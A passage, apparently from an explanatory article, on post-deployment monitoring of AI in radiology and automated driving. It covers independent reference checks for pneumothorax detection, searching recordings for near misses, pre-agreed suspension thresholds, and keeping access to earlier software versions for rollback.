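A better reference would use information that the draft cannot influence. Radiologists could record whether they see a pneumothorax before opening the draft, at least in a random sample of cases. Hospitals could also compare signed reports with later CT scans. The college plans to connect its registry to patient records, which would make such comparisons easier.

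Failures in cars can go unnoticed in a similar way. UN rules will require manufacturers to report on their vehicles in service, but if a car fails to slow down for a pedestrian who jumps back in time, there is no crash to report. The manufacturer would have to search its recordings for near misses, and a search that relies on the driving model's own detections would overlook the pedestrians the model missed.

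A signal is useful only if someone has decided in advance what to do about it. The safety case could specify, for example, that eight disagreements about pneumothorax in six months suspend the detection claim until experts have reviewed them. The American College of Radiology's suggested responses to a decline include conducting an audit, suspending the software and returning to the previous version. The Radiological Society of North America wants hospitals to keep long-term access to earlier versions, so they can find out whether an update caused a problem. If the supplier has already shut down the old encoder, the hospital can't compare the two versions or return to the earlier one.
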